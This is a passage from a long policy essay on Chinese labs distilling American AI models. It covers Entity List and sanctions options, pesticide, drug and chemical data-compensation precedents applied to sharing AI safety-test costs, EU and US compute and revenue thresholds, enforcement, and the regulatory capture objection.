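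American suppliers need a licence to sell to foreign organisations on the Entity List. To add an organisation, the Commerce Department needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it threatens American security or foreign policy. Just Security proposes starting with this list for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with an exception for talks about AI safety. If that failed, the president would use emergency powers to cut the companies off from American cloud computing and to sanction the proxy operators and individual engineers. Full sanctions on the companies would come last. China could retaliate by restricting exports of the rare minerals that American industry needs.

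Zhipu's record suggests that listing alone won't stop distillation. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's army. Anthropic says Zhipu collected millions of exchanges with Claude in 2026, and Zhipu later released GLM-5.3. Listed companies can also create new subsidiaries within weeks and rent computing power abroad. Sanctions on proxy services look better targeted, because distillation campaigns depend on these services, which have no other claim to protection.

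China defends distillation as a standard technique and has offered only to act against theft of intellectual property. Its government doesn't tell companies to distil American models, but in January 2026 eight agencies issued a policy package that includes guidance on using distillation in manufacturing. Reuters reports that Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. On November 16, two days before Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to meet at a summit in Shenzhen, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

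### Whether a dependent follower is safer

An *Economist* article republished by Hindustan Times suggests that American labs may come to regret cutting off companies that copy their models. If Chinese companies progress mainly by learning from American models, they will slow down when American labs do. That would make it easier for Washington to regulate AI, which it has been reluctant to do mainly for fear of handing China the advantage. If Chinese companies learned to do without American models, they would keep progressing even if American labs slowed down.

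A simple model shows what this depends on. Let G be the gap between leader and follower in points on some capability index. The leader gains v points a year, and the follower gains a points from its own research plus a fraction b of the gap, which it learns from the leader. The gap then changes at the rate

dG/dt = v − a − bG

and settles at G = (v − a)/b. Suppose that v is 15. The last two columns describe what happens if the leader then stops completely.

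| Follower | a | b | Usual lag | Time until it catches a stopped leader | Its speed after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies freely | 5 | 2 | 4 months | 6.6 months | 5 points a year |
| Can't distil, own research unchanged | 5 | 1 | 8 months | 13.2 months | 5 points a year |
| Can't distil, doubles own research | 10 | 1 | 4 months | 4.9 months | 10 points a year |

The numbers are invented, except for the doubling of the lag when b is halved, which roughly matches Khan's estimate. If the follower does the same amount of its own research after being cut off, the leader is better off on every measure and can pause for twice as long. If the follower responds by doubling its own research, the usual lag does not increase, and the follower overtakes a paused leader sooner and then advances twice as fast.

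The likelier outcome depends mostly on computing power. ByteDance accepted falling behind to become more self-sufficient, which it could afford because it has other sources of revenue. A start-up such as Moonshot has less money to fall back on, and export controls limit how much research any Chinese company can do, so doubling that research quickly would be hard. Some Chinese research is already independent, though. Fedasiuk credits DeepSeek-R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating agents as homegrown. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

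The argument for keeping followers dependent on distillation gets stronger over a longer period. Researchers at Chinese labs think that if AI systems begin to build their own successors, the process may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. A follower that had built this infrastructure after losing access to Claude would be better placed to continue on its own.

A follower that depends on copying American models is still dangerous, because it can publish a model without safeguards a few months after each American release. Someone who worries mainly about criminals and terrorists should want to stop the copying. Tolerating some of it makes more sense to someone who worries mainly about a race in which neither country can risk slowing down.

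## Making followers share the cost of safety tests: the pesticide, drug and chemical precedents

Governments have faced a similar free-riding problem with pesticides, medicines and industrial chemicals. The first company to sell a new substance has to pay for safety tests. If other companies can then sell the same substance using those results for free, they can charge less than the company that paid. If they have to repeat the tests, they spend money to learn little, and customers wait longer for a cheaper product.

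Lawmakers have two main ways to limit free-riding on safety tests. *Data exclusivity* is a period in which later applicants may not rely on the first company's tests. *Data compensation* lets them rely on the tests if they pay towards the cost. An AI law of the second kind would let followers use the leaders' safety work but require them to pay part of its cost.

### Pesticides: ten years alone, then payment

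Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). An applicant must either submit safety tests or cite tests that EPA already holds.

Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, a company that registers a new active ingredient gets ten years of exclusive use, during which nobody else can cite its tests without written permission. It can earn up to three more years by registering the pesticide for minor uses. A later company can cite other tests, or the same tests once exclusive use ends, without permission, but it must first offer to pay the company that submitted them. Fifteen years after a test was submitted, anyone can cite it for free.

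The 10-year exclusive-use period starts at registration, but the 15-year compensation period starts when the data are submitted. If EPA takes two years to review the first application, exclusive use ends 12 years after submission, and later companies have to pay for the data only if they apply in the following three years.

The two companies negotiate the price. If they haven't agreed after 90 days, either can ask the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service to appoint an arbitrator, whose fee they split equally. The arbitrator's decision is final unless there was fraud or misconduct. A first company that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and a later company that refuses loses its registration. EPA registers the later product without waiting for the price to be settled. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* says that the agency stays out of payment disputes, and that applicants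 can cite published articles and government studies without paying.

Congress has also allowed people who qualify to get health and safety data from EPA since 1978, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), though EPA can't give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the company that submitted it consents. A competitor who has read a study still has to pay before EPA will count it towards a registration.

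### Thirteen years of litigation

It took Congress two attempts to write these rules. In 1972 it let EPA use one company's data to judge another's product and told EPA to set the price when the companies couldn't agree. But it exempted trade secrets without defining them. Companies that had paid for tests claimed that the results were trade secrets, and several courts agreed. New registrations "ground to a virtual halt", according to a Senate report quoted in the Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985). EPA also lacked the expertise to work out what the data were worth. The large manufacturers and the trade groups for later entrants eventually agreed on private arbitration as a compromise, and Congress adopted it in 1978.

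Some large manufacturers then challenged the new law. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the safety data it had submitted, and a trial judge found that the law gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". In 1984 the Supreme Court rejected most of Monsanto's claim. It held that the government does not take a company's property when the company knows the rules and submits data in exchange for the right to sell its product. The Court made an exception for trade-secret data submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the law had promised confidentiality. Even for that data, Monsanto had to seek payment through arbitration before it could claim any shortfall from the government.

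By the same reasoning, Congress could probably require AI developers to share tests they submit after a law takes effect. It would have more trouble requiring them to share results they have already given the government under a promise of secrecy.

In 1985 the Supreme Court also upheld the use of arbitrators, which 13 manufacturers had challenged. One of them, Stauffer, had already gone through an arbitration with PPG over the ingredients butylate and EPTC. The arbitration lasted many months and produced 2,700 pages of transcript. Stauffer said the award was about $50 million too small, and PPG sued to have it set aside.

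A $50 million shortfall is more than twice what Monsanto had spent on all its safety data, so Stauffer probably wanted much more than a share of its testing costs. FIFRA doesn't define what the payment is for. Suppose a test cost $12 million, and citing it lets a later company start selling three years sooner, at a profit of $5 million a year. An arbitrator could defend an award of $6 million, which is half the cost of the test, or $15 million, which is the profit from those three years. The Supreme Court left open whether Congress had given arbitrators too little guidance.

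*Health and Safety Data*, a law review article written after the Monsanto ruling, argued that regulations with several policy goals had often given the first company too little protection. Later companies could also be slow to pay. In *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002), reported in ELR, a federal court still had to confirm that judges can enforce an arbitrator's award.

### Drugs: a few years alone, then free use

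Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a generic copy of most American drugs had to prove safety and effectiveness itself, because the original company's unpublished trials were trade secrets. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 ended this requirement. A generic company now has to show, among other things, that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form as the original and is *bioequivalent*, meaning that the body absorbs the active ingredient at the same rate and to the same extent. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then relies on its earlier findings about the original's safety and effectiveness.

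The generic company pays nothing for this, but it may have to wait. A drug whose active ingredient FDA has never approved before gets five years of exclusivity, or four if the generic company claims that the patent is invalid or that its product doesn't infringe it (FDA, *Small Business Assistance*). A change to an existing drug, such as a new use, gets three years if it needed new clinical trials. Exclusivity only stops competitors from relying on the original trials, so a competitor that runs a full set of its own can apply at any time. FDA published draft guidance in 2026 because it is still unclear which trials earn the three years (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA drafts guidance explaining 3-year clinical investigation exclusivity for new drugs*).

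Generic drugs spread quickly after 1984. Cook's 1998 study for the Congressional Budget Office, *How Increased Competition from Generic Drugs Has Affected Prices and Returns*, found that only 35% of top-selling drugs with expired patents had generic versions in 1983, while nearly all did by the late 1990s. Both figures exclude antibiotics, which already had a shorter approval process. The average wait for a generic after a patent expired fell from more than three years to less than three months. Generics' share of prescription drugs sold rose from 19% in 1984 to 43% in 1996, and generics saved buyers roughly $8 billion to $10 billion in 1994.

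Cook estimated that stronger generic competition had lowered the average return from marketing a new drug by about 12%, or $27 million in 1990 dollars. Part of the fall came from state laws that let pharmacists substitute generics and from insurers that encouraged it. The estimate already accounts for the longer patents that Hatch-Waxman gave drug companies in return. Those roughly made up for generics arriving sooner, but not for the larger number of them.

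Generic drug makers' free use of the trials was tolerable because drug companies earn most of their return while a patent keeps copies off the market. AI leaders have no comparable protection, since a follower can train a similar model without infringing anything and may release it three months later.

### Chemicals: no data, no market

The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, applies the principle "no data, no market" to companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year. Companies that register the same substance submit most of the safety data together. By the end of the phase-in for existing chemicals in 2018, firms had filed nearly 90,000 registrations, so sharing can work on a large scale.

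A newcomer has to ask existing registrants for their tests on vertebrate animals before running its own. The firms must make every effort to set the cost in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way, and no firm has to pay for information that its own registration doesn't require. A small producer usually needs less data than a large one and so owes less. If the firms can't agree, the newcomer owes an equal share by default, which the earlier registrant can enforce in national courts. Article 25, *Objectives and general rules* (2015), makes study summaries free to use 12 years after a firm submits them. It also forbids registrants to exchange production volumes, sales or market shares, because competitors could use these to fix prices.

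In 2016 the EU adopted rules clarifying what counts as fair cost sharing under REACH, its chemicals law. Agreements between companies should itemise and justify the cost of each study, and adjust everyone's share when a new company joins, according to the Rose Sheet's *EC Adopts Reg Clarifying REACH Joint Submission, Data-Sharing Duties* (2016). JD Supra's *EU Publishes Regulation Regarding REACH* (2016) says the rules aimed partly to end excessive charges and to remove concerns that newcomers were paying for studies they didn't need. The rules also covered old agreements, so companies had to review them, according to Steptoe's *EU Commission Publishes REACH Data Sharing Regulation* (2016). Newcomers, many of them presumably small, had evidently been complaining, but the complaints don't show how many of them paid too much or gave up.

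The American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, has no general rule that every chemical needs a full set of tests. EPA can order a chemical's makers to test it. It can excuse a company when another is already doing the test, but the excused company then has to reimburse part of the cost. The duty to reimburse lasts five years from submission of the results, or as long as the results took to produce if that is longer. If the companies can't agree on the amount, EPA sets it under rules that start from each company's share of production.

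| Law | Later companies can't rely on the tests | Later companies can rely on them if they pay | If companies disagree on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFRA (US pesticides) | 10 years from registration, up to 13 with minor uses | Until 15 years after submission | An arbitrator decides |
| Hatch-Waxman (US drugs) | 5 years for a new ingredient, 3 for new trials of a known one | Never, because use is free | No payment |
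| REACH (EU chemicals) | No such period | Until 12 years after submission | Equal shares by default |
| Toxic Substances Control Act (US chemicals) | No such period | 5 years from submission, or longer | EPA decides, starting from production shares |

### Splitting a $12 million test

Suppose company A spends $12 million testing a substance and sells 6 million units of it. Companies B, C and D enter the market later and sell 2 million, 1.5 million and 0.5 million units. The table shows what the test adds to each company's cost per unit.

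| Arrangement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later companies use the test free | $2.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Every company repeats the test | $2.00 | $6.00 | $8.00 | $24.00 |
| Equal shares, $3 million each | $0.50 | $1.50 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Shares in proportion to sales | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |

When the later companies pay nothing, each can undercut A by $2. Equal shares reverse the advantage. A can now undercut D by $5.50, and D will probably leave the market or never enter it. Splitting by sales removes the advantage on both sides. If company i sells vᵢ units and the test costs C, company i pays

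C × vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

and the cost per unit is the same for everybody. A pays $7.2 million, B $2.4 million, C $1.8 million and D $0.6 million.

Equal shares are easier to administer than a split by sales when companies join one at a time. B pays A $6 million when it joins. C then pays $2 million each to A and B, and D pays $1 million to each of the other three, which leaves each company having paid $3 million. A split by sales has to be recalculated every year, and because REACH bans companies from exchanging sales figures, they would have to give them to a neutral accountant.

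Neither split pays A for the risk of failure. According to the findings in the Monsanto case, the average company screened and tested 20,000 other chemicals for every one it marketed, and a follower contributes only to the cost of testing the successful one. A might therefore ask for more than a share of that cost, as Stauffer apparently did.

Compensation could still solve the four-lab problem, in which a safety result costs 5 and is worth 3 to each lab. If a rule split the cost equally, one lab could pay the 5 and later collect 1.25 from each of the others. It would end up paying 1.25 for a result worth 3 to it, so it would do the research without a prior agreement. But it has to be confident that the other three will need the result and pay for it.

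### Different models, different results

A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, so trials of one are good evidence about the other. But a follower's model has different weights, and often different training data and a different design, so Claude's low rate of compliance with dangerous requests is no evidence about Kimi's. Even distillation, the closest AI equivalent to copying a drug, doesn't reliably transfer refusals. In Tang and Yen's experiment, the student model was almost five times as compliant with harmful requests as its teacher, so a regulator that accepted the teacher's tests for the student would have approved a much less safe model.

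In a few cases the product is the same. A hosting company that runs an unmodified copy of an open-weight model could rely on the developer's model tests, though not on tests of classifiers that the host doesn't run. A company that builds an app on Claude through Anthropic's service is in a similar position. Federal pesticide regulations have an equivalent, the formulators' exemption. A firm that buys a registered ingredient and mixes it into its own product doesn't have to supply the ingredient's safety data again, because the supplier has already met that requirement.

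Drug law also has a middle route, which suits AI better than the rules for generics. A company with a modified drug can rely partly on published studies or on FDA's findings about an earlier drug, and supply the remaining studies itself. A follower could likewise reuse any safety work that doesn't depend on the particular model, and do its own testing for the rest.

| What the leader paid for | Can a follower reuse it? | What the follower still has to do |
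|---|---|---|
| Results of testing the leader's model | No | Test its own model |
| Test questions and simulated networks | Yes, if they stay secret | Run them on its own model |
| A trial of whether people do harm more easily with the model | Partly | Recruit people to use its own model |
| Research into how an attack would work and where attackers get stuck | Yes | Check whether its model helps with those steps |
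| Classifiers that read text | Yes, on a service it controls | Pay for running them and check for wrong refusals |
| Probes that read the model's internal activity | No | Train its own |

Test questions are harder to share than chemical data. Sharing data on a chemical doesn't change how it performs in tests, but a developer that has the questions can train its model on them, after which a good score means little. Questions about hacking and biology may also help attackers. An independent tester, such as AISI, could keep the questions secret, run them on each developer's model for a fee, and pass part of what followers pay to whoever wrote the questions.

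A controlled trial compares people who use a model with people who use only the internet and other ordinary tools. The second group's results don't depend on the model, so a later developer could save perhaps half the cost by reusing them. Those results become less reliable over time because the ordinary tools improve. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index had run such a trial on the model under review, so there is little to share yet.

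Other companies could reuse only some of Anthropic's classifiers. A classifier that reads prompts and answers should work on another company's chatbot, perhaps after some adjustment. But the probe in Anthropic's least compute-intensive system works only on Claude, so a follower would have to run the small classifier instead, which takes more compute. If the payment also covered Anthropic's labelled training examples, the follower could train its own probe.

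### What followers would pay, and who would decide

Only part of a leader's safety spending would be shareable. The leader in the earlier example spends $500 million a year on fixed safety costs and sells a quadrillion tokens. If $50 million of that spending goes on things a follower could reuse, and one follower sells a tenth as many tokens, splitting the $50 million by sales would have the follower pay about $4.5 million. Each company would then pay about 4.5 cents per million tokens for the shared part.

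This payment would return less than 1% of the leader's safety budget and barely narrow the price gap between leaders and followers, which can be several dollars per million tokens. It would matter more to the follower, since 4.5 cents is 14% of the price of a model as cheap as DeepSeek V3.2, at $0.32 per million tokens. With equal shares, the follower would owe $25 million, or 25 cents per million tokens, and might not survive. An AI law would therefore have to split costs by use or exempt small developers.

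FIFRA's history is a good reason not to let a regulator set the price. EPA couldn't value pesticide data, and a set of hacking tests that a lab built partly for its own purposes would probably be harder to value. Leading labs would have reason to overcharge, since a high price would both earn them more and burden a competitor. REACH's requirement to itemise and justify each cost would help, and arbitrators could settle the remaining disputes.

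An AI scheme would need FIFRA's rule that registration goes ahead while the companies argue over payment, because the 90 days allowed for negotiation are almost as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's whole lag behind the frontier in December. The payment period would also need to be much shorter than FIFRA's 15 years, or even the five years of the Toxic Substances Control Act, because a set of hacking tests written in 2026 may be too easy to be useful by 2028.

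Labs publish much of their safety research for free, and a badly designed cost-sharing rule could discourage them from doing so. Under FIFRA, later applicants must compensate companies for relying on their unpublished studies but can use published articles without paying. If an AI law copied this, a lab would earn more by keeping its methods private. Congress partly avoided this problem for pesticides by letting people read the data that companies submit while still requiring later applicants to pay for relying on them. An AI law could go further and require followers to pay for a lab's method even if the lab has published it.

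A law could also ease the antitrust worries that Felstead thinks may deter labs from joint testing. When EPA demands more tests of a pesticide already on sale, FIFRA expressly allows the companies that sell it to share the work or the cost. If they can't agree on terms within 60 days, any of them can go to arbitration.

### Developers who don't need permission

These laws can make later companies pay because those companies need government registration or approval to sell their products. A pesticide maker that ignores an arbitration award loses its registration and can't legally sell the product. The United States doesn't require approval before a developer releases an AI model, so a follower that skips the tests owes nothing. Data compensation would therefore have to accompany mandatory testing, and would determine only who pays for the tests.

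Even then, a developer in Hangzhou could publish its weights without selling anything in America. REACH puts the duty to register a foreign-made chemical on its importer, unless the maker appoints a representative in the EU. The AI equivalent of an importer would be an American hosting company that sells access to a Chinese model. A law could require the host to show that somebody had tested the model, and to pay a share of the testing cost based on the number of tokens it sold. Basing the share on the host's sales would also solve the problem that a developer who gives a model away has few sales of its own.

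Hosts would have a reason to choose models whose developers had already done the testing, which might encourage Moonshot or DeepSeek to test theirs. But nobody can reliably block a download the way customs officers can block a shipment of untested weedkiller. People who run a model on their own computers would escape the system, including the criminals the safeguards are meant to stop.

Some leaders, or the American government, might refuse to share with Chinese developers at any price, much as FIFRA keeps pesticide data from foreign companies. Refusing makes sense for a list of working jailbreaks or for research into biological attacks. But improving the followers with the weakest safeguards would do the most good. An independent tester would partly solve this problem if Chinese companies were willing to let an American or British body test their models.

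### Why exclusivity would backfire

Exclusivity encourages research by making competitors wait, and the wait is safe for pesticides because an unregistered product stays off the market. If an AI law gave a lab exclusive use of a safety method but didn't require approval for release, followers would still release their models, without the method. If Anthropic had had five years of exclusive rights to constitutional training from December 2022, DeepSeek couldn't have used it in V3 two years later. It might have found a substitute or done less safety training.

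If the law did require approval, exclusivity would protect the leaders' sales better than almost any other rule. A five-year exclusivity period would be about nine to twenty times as long as the current lag of three to seven months, so followers that couldn't afford their own tests would stay out of the market through many generations of models. A follower with enough money could repeat the tests, as drug companies may. This would be less wasteful than repeating drug tests, because each model needs much of the testing anyway and a second team might find dangers that the first missed. But the cost would fall hardest on small developers, which already have few safety staff.

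Compensation has a milder form of the same problem, since any price discourages some followers from using a method that could be shared for free. The case for charging is strongest for expensive tests that the law would require followers to obtain anyway. It is weakest for methods that followers may leave out, such as refusal training, because charging for them would raise little money and lead to more models that answer dangerous requests.

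### Proposals for AI

Published proposals to apply data compensation to AI are hard to find. The nearest appears to be Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, which proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would start the fund by bringing together its founding members and providing the first money. The fund is meant to give outside evaluators steadier income than philanthropy provides and to keep them independent of the companies they assess.

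Unlike data compensation, the fund collects from frontier companies before anyone has done the tests, so a follower that appears a year later owes nothing. The fund could borrow REACH's rule for newcomers. A developer whose model reached the capability the fund had been testing for would pay a share based on its use, and the fund would credit earlier members. Joining would also have to be worth the money, so the fund could offer to run its secret tests on the newcomer's model and publish the result, which a corporate customer might ask to see even where no law required it.

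## The same safety rules for every developer, and the regulatory capture objection

A minimum safety standard for every developer directly addresses followers' missing safeguards. Restrictions on distillation don't make a follower add safeguards, and cost-sharing only settles who pays for tests that a law already requires. Critics object that the leading labs would shape a common standard to suit themselves and that small competitors would bear most of the burden.

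### What a common floor changes

In the earlier pricing example, a follower that spent nothing on safety could undercut a leader by 60 cents per million tokens. If a law makes both companies run classifiers and carry out tests that cost $50 million a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's sales also has to spend 60 cents per million tokens, so its advantage disappears.

A common safety floor also removes advantages unrelated to price. If every lab has to test its models before release, none gains a month by skipping the tests. Customers refused by a leader can't get the same help from a follower, and a leader can't use a follower's carelessness as a reason to relax its own standards. In Gan's model of three competing labs, one lab's restraint achieved less than a third of what a common rule did.

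Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that competition was fierce and that some companies might release products they hadn't tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

A safety floor works only under three conditions. It has to cover every developer whose model could do serious harm, because people who want to misuse a model will look for one the law doesn't cover. Somebody has to enforce it. And it has to require protection, such as working classifiers or a delay until the developer fixes a problem, because a company that can comply by writing a report still avoids nearly all of what a careful lab spends on safety.

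### Who has to follow the current rules

| Rules | Who they cover | What triggers the main safety duties | What those duties are |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
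| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | As in California, plus over $100 million in computing costs | Much as in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | As in California | Much as in California, plus a yearly outside audit |
| China's binding rules | Companies offering AI services in China | No threshold based on capability | Pass a security assessment, file algorithms, label content, refuse banned requests |
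| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Signing | Run internal controls, hire an outside evaluator, set up a board committee |

The AI Act has the widest reach. It applies to companies outside the EU and to models that people can download for free, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though developers of free open-source models can skip the documentation. These duties do little to prevent misuse. The Act's safety duties apply only to models with *systemic risk*, and open-source models in that category lose their exemption from the documentation requirement.

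The three American state laws are similar. Since New York overhauled its RAISE Act in 2026, all three have put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). One exception is New York's requirement of $100 million in computing costs, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, reads the laws as covering anyone whose models are accessible to users in these states, even without an office there.

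Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta, Nvidia and xAI are followers by some measures, but no Chinese developer signed, and neither did Mistral or Amazon.

### Models that fall below the thresholds

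Training compute is a convenient threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it doesn't measure capability, and followers are good at reaching a given capability with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 3% below the EU's threshold and about a tenth of the American one. Even GPT-5 falls below the American threshold if Epoch's more speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ is right. Crowell & Moring says that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

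That growth won't necessarily bring the followers in. Suppose a leader uses 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that can break into company networks, and that better methods cut the computing needed for the same ability by a factor of three each year. Six months later a follower needs

1.5 × 10²⁶ / √3 ≈ 8.7 × 10²⁵

operations and escapes the American laws with an equally dangerous model. Copying the leader's answers could reduce the figure further.

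The American laws also have a revenue threshold. A company becomes a large frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Alibaba, Amazon and Meta easily exceed that because of their other businesses. An independent start-up that gives its best model away might stay below $500 million for years, no matter how many people use it. In Illinois, a developer that passes the compute threshold but not the revenue one has to publish a short report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It also has to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework or pay for an audit.

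The EU has no revenue threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. DeepSeek's V4-Pro might therefore be designated even though it falls 3% short of the compute threshold.

But the comparison with the most advanced models gives followers an argument for exemption. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can try to show that it isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve. A follower six months behind could truthfully say that several models are better than its own, but that doesn't make its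 model less useful to a criminal. The developer has to prove its case, and the Commission also looks at how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument won't always succeed. A standard tied to what a model can do, such as completing a particular simulated attack, would avoid the problem.

### How the EU counts copied answers

A follower that trains on a leader's answers benefits from two large amounts of computing it didn't pay for directly, one that trained the leader's model and one that produced the answers. The Commission's guidelines leave out the first and count part of the second.

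If a model learns from synthetic data (text that another model wrote) that isn't public, the developer has to count the computing used to generate it, including for answers it threw away. A developer that generated 100 samples and kept the best 10 has to count all 100. It doesn't have to count the computing used to generate public synthetic data, and it never has to count the training of the model that wrote the data.

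The Commission's own approximation shows how much this adds. It estimates the computing needed to train a large language model as

C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. About two of the six operations per parameter belong to the forward pass, in which the model computes its output, and four to the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. Writing text needs only forward passes, so generating D tokens takes about

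G ≈ 2PD

Generating a trillion tokens with a 500-billion-parameter teacher takes about 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 10²⁴ operations. Adding that to the total for a model like V4-Pro would bring it to 1.07 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold. If the teacher took as much computing to train as Epoch estimates GPT-5 did, the follower would count 10²⁴ operations for generating the tokens and leave out 66 times as many for training the teacher.

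Even the compute that counts is hard to check. A company that distils Claude doesn't know how many parameters Claude has, so it can't accurately calculate the compute used to generate Claude's answers, and reporting the correct figure would amount to admitting the distillation. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reported 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith might have used 1.26 × 10²⁵. On a literal reading of the rules, a follower could also publish the answers it collected and stop counting that compute.

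The Illinois definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. A follower would presumably count the small amount of computing it used to train on a leader's answers and leave out the computing the leader used.

### Paperwork and protection

Illinois goes furthest among the three states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they will identify and respond to models that could cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. To count, the incident must involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

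The developer must follow its framework and publish a summary of its risk tests when it releases a model. It must report a serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From 2028, an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check each year whether it complied, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed.

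However, each developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, so a company whose framework promises little can pass the audit by doing little. The framework and audit rules don't require classifiers, set a minimum refusal rate or forbid the release of a dangerous model, but they make it risky for a company to promise more than it delivers. Customers and journalists can also compare the published frameworks.

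One definition in the Illinois law is stricter than some labs' own policies. A developer can disregard the risk from information only if people can already find it somewhere other than a foundation model. So a leader can't dismiss a danger by pointing out that a follower's chatbot would give the same answer, an argument that would let each lab use the other's model as an excuse.

The EU comes closer to requiring protection, because a developer has to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them. A developer also can't get a model out of the systemic-risk category by planning safeguards for it. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab 48. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Joel Christoph,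 a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, calls Meta the most prominent developer outside the code. He warns that the system could produce paperwork that satisfies the law but contains little information about safety.

China's rules are the clearest example of a government dictating how a model must behave, but the binding ones leave out frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. Signatories to the White House accord did agree to monitor their models for dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to keep them from breaking into other systems. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own.

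### Who enforces the rules

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million figure matters for followers because a developer that gives its model away may have so little turnover that a 3% fine would not deter it.

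In late August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about complying, and it concerned copyright and transparency. The other asked about safety, security and outside testing. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. (Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before the AI Office.)

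Cash.ch reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests, and Arab 48 says that Chinese companies did too. It isn't clear whether the Chinese companies got the safety questions or only those about copyright. A request doesn't mean that the Commission has found a violation.

The AI Office has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The law also gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, including DeepSeek's original R1. By then R1 will be two and a half years old, and few people will care whether it complies.

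American penalties are much smaller. Illinois' attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $7.6 million an hour, so it would take in the larger amount in under half an hour. For a leading developer, damage to its reputation would probably matter more than the money.

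The EU therefore comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but its enforcement is only months old and its list of covered models may miss capable followers.

### The capture objection

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. One of the most valuable things a government can do for existing companies is keep out new competitors. His example was the American airline regulator, which had not approved a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Companies tend to get their way because there are few of them and each has a lot at stake. Their customers fail to organise because of another free-rider problem, since each loses only a little and can leave the effort to others.

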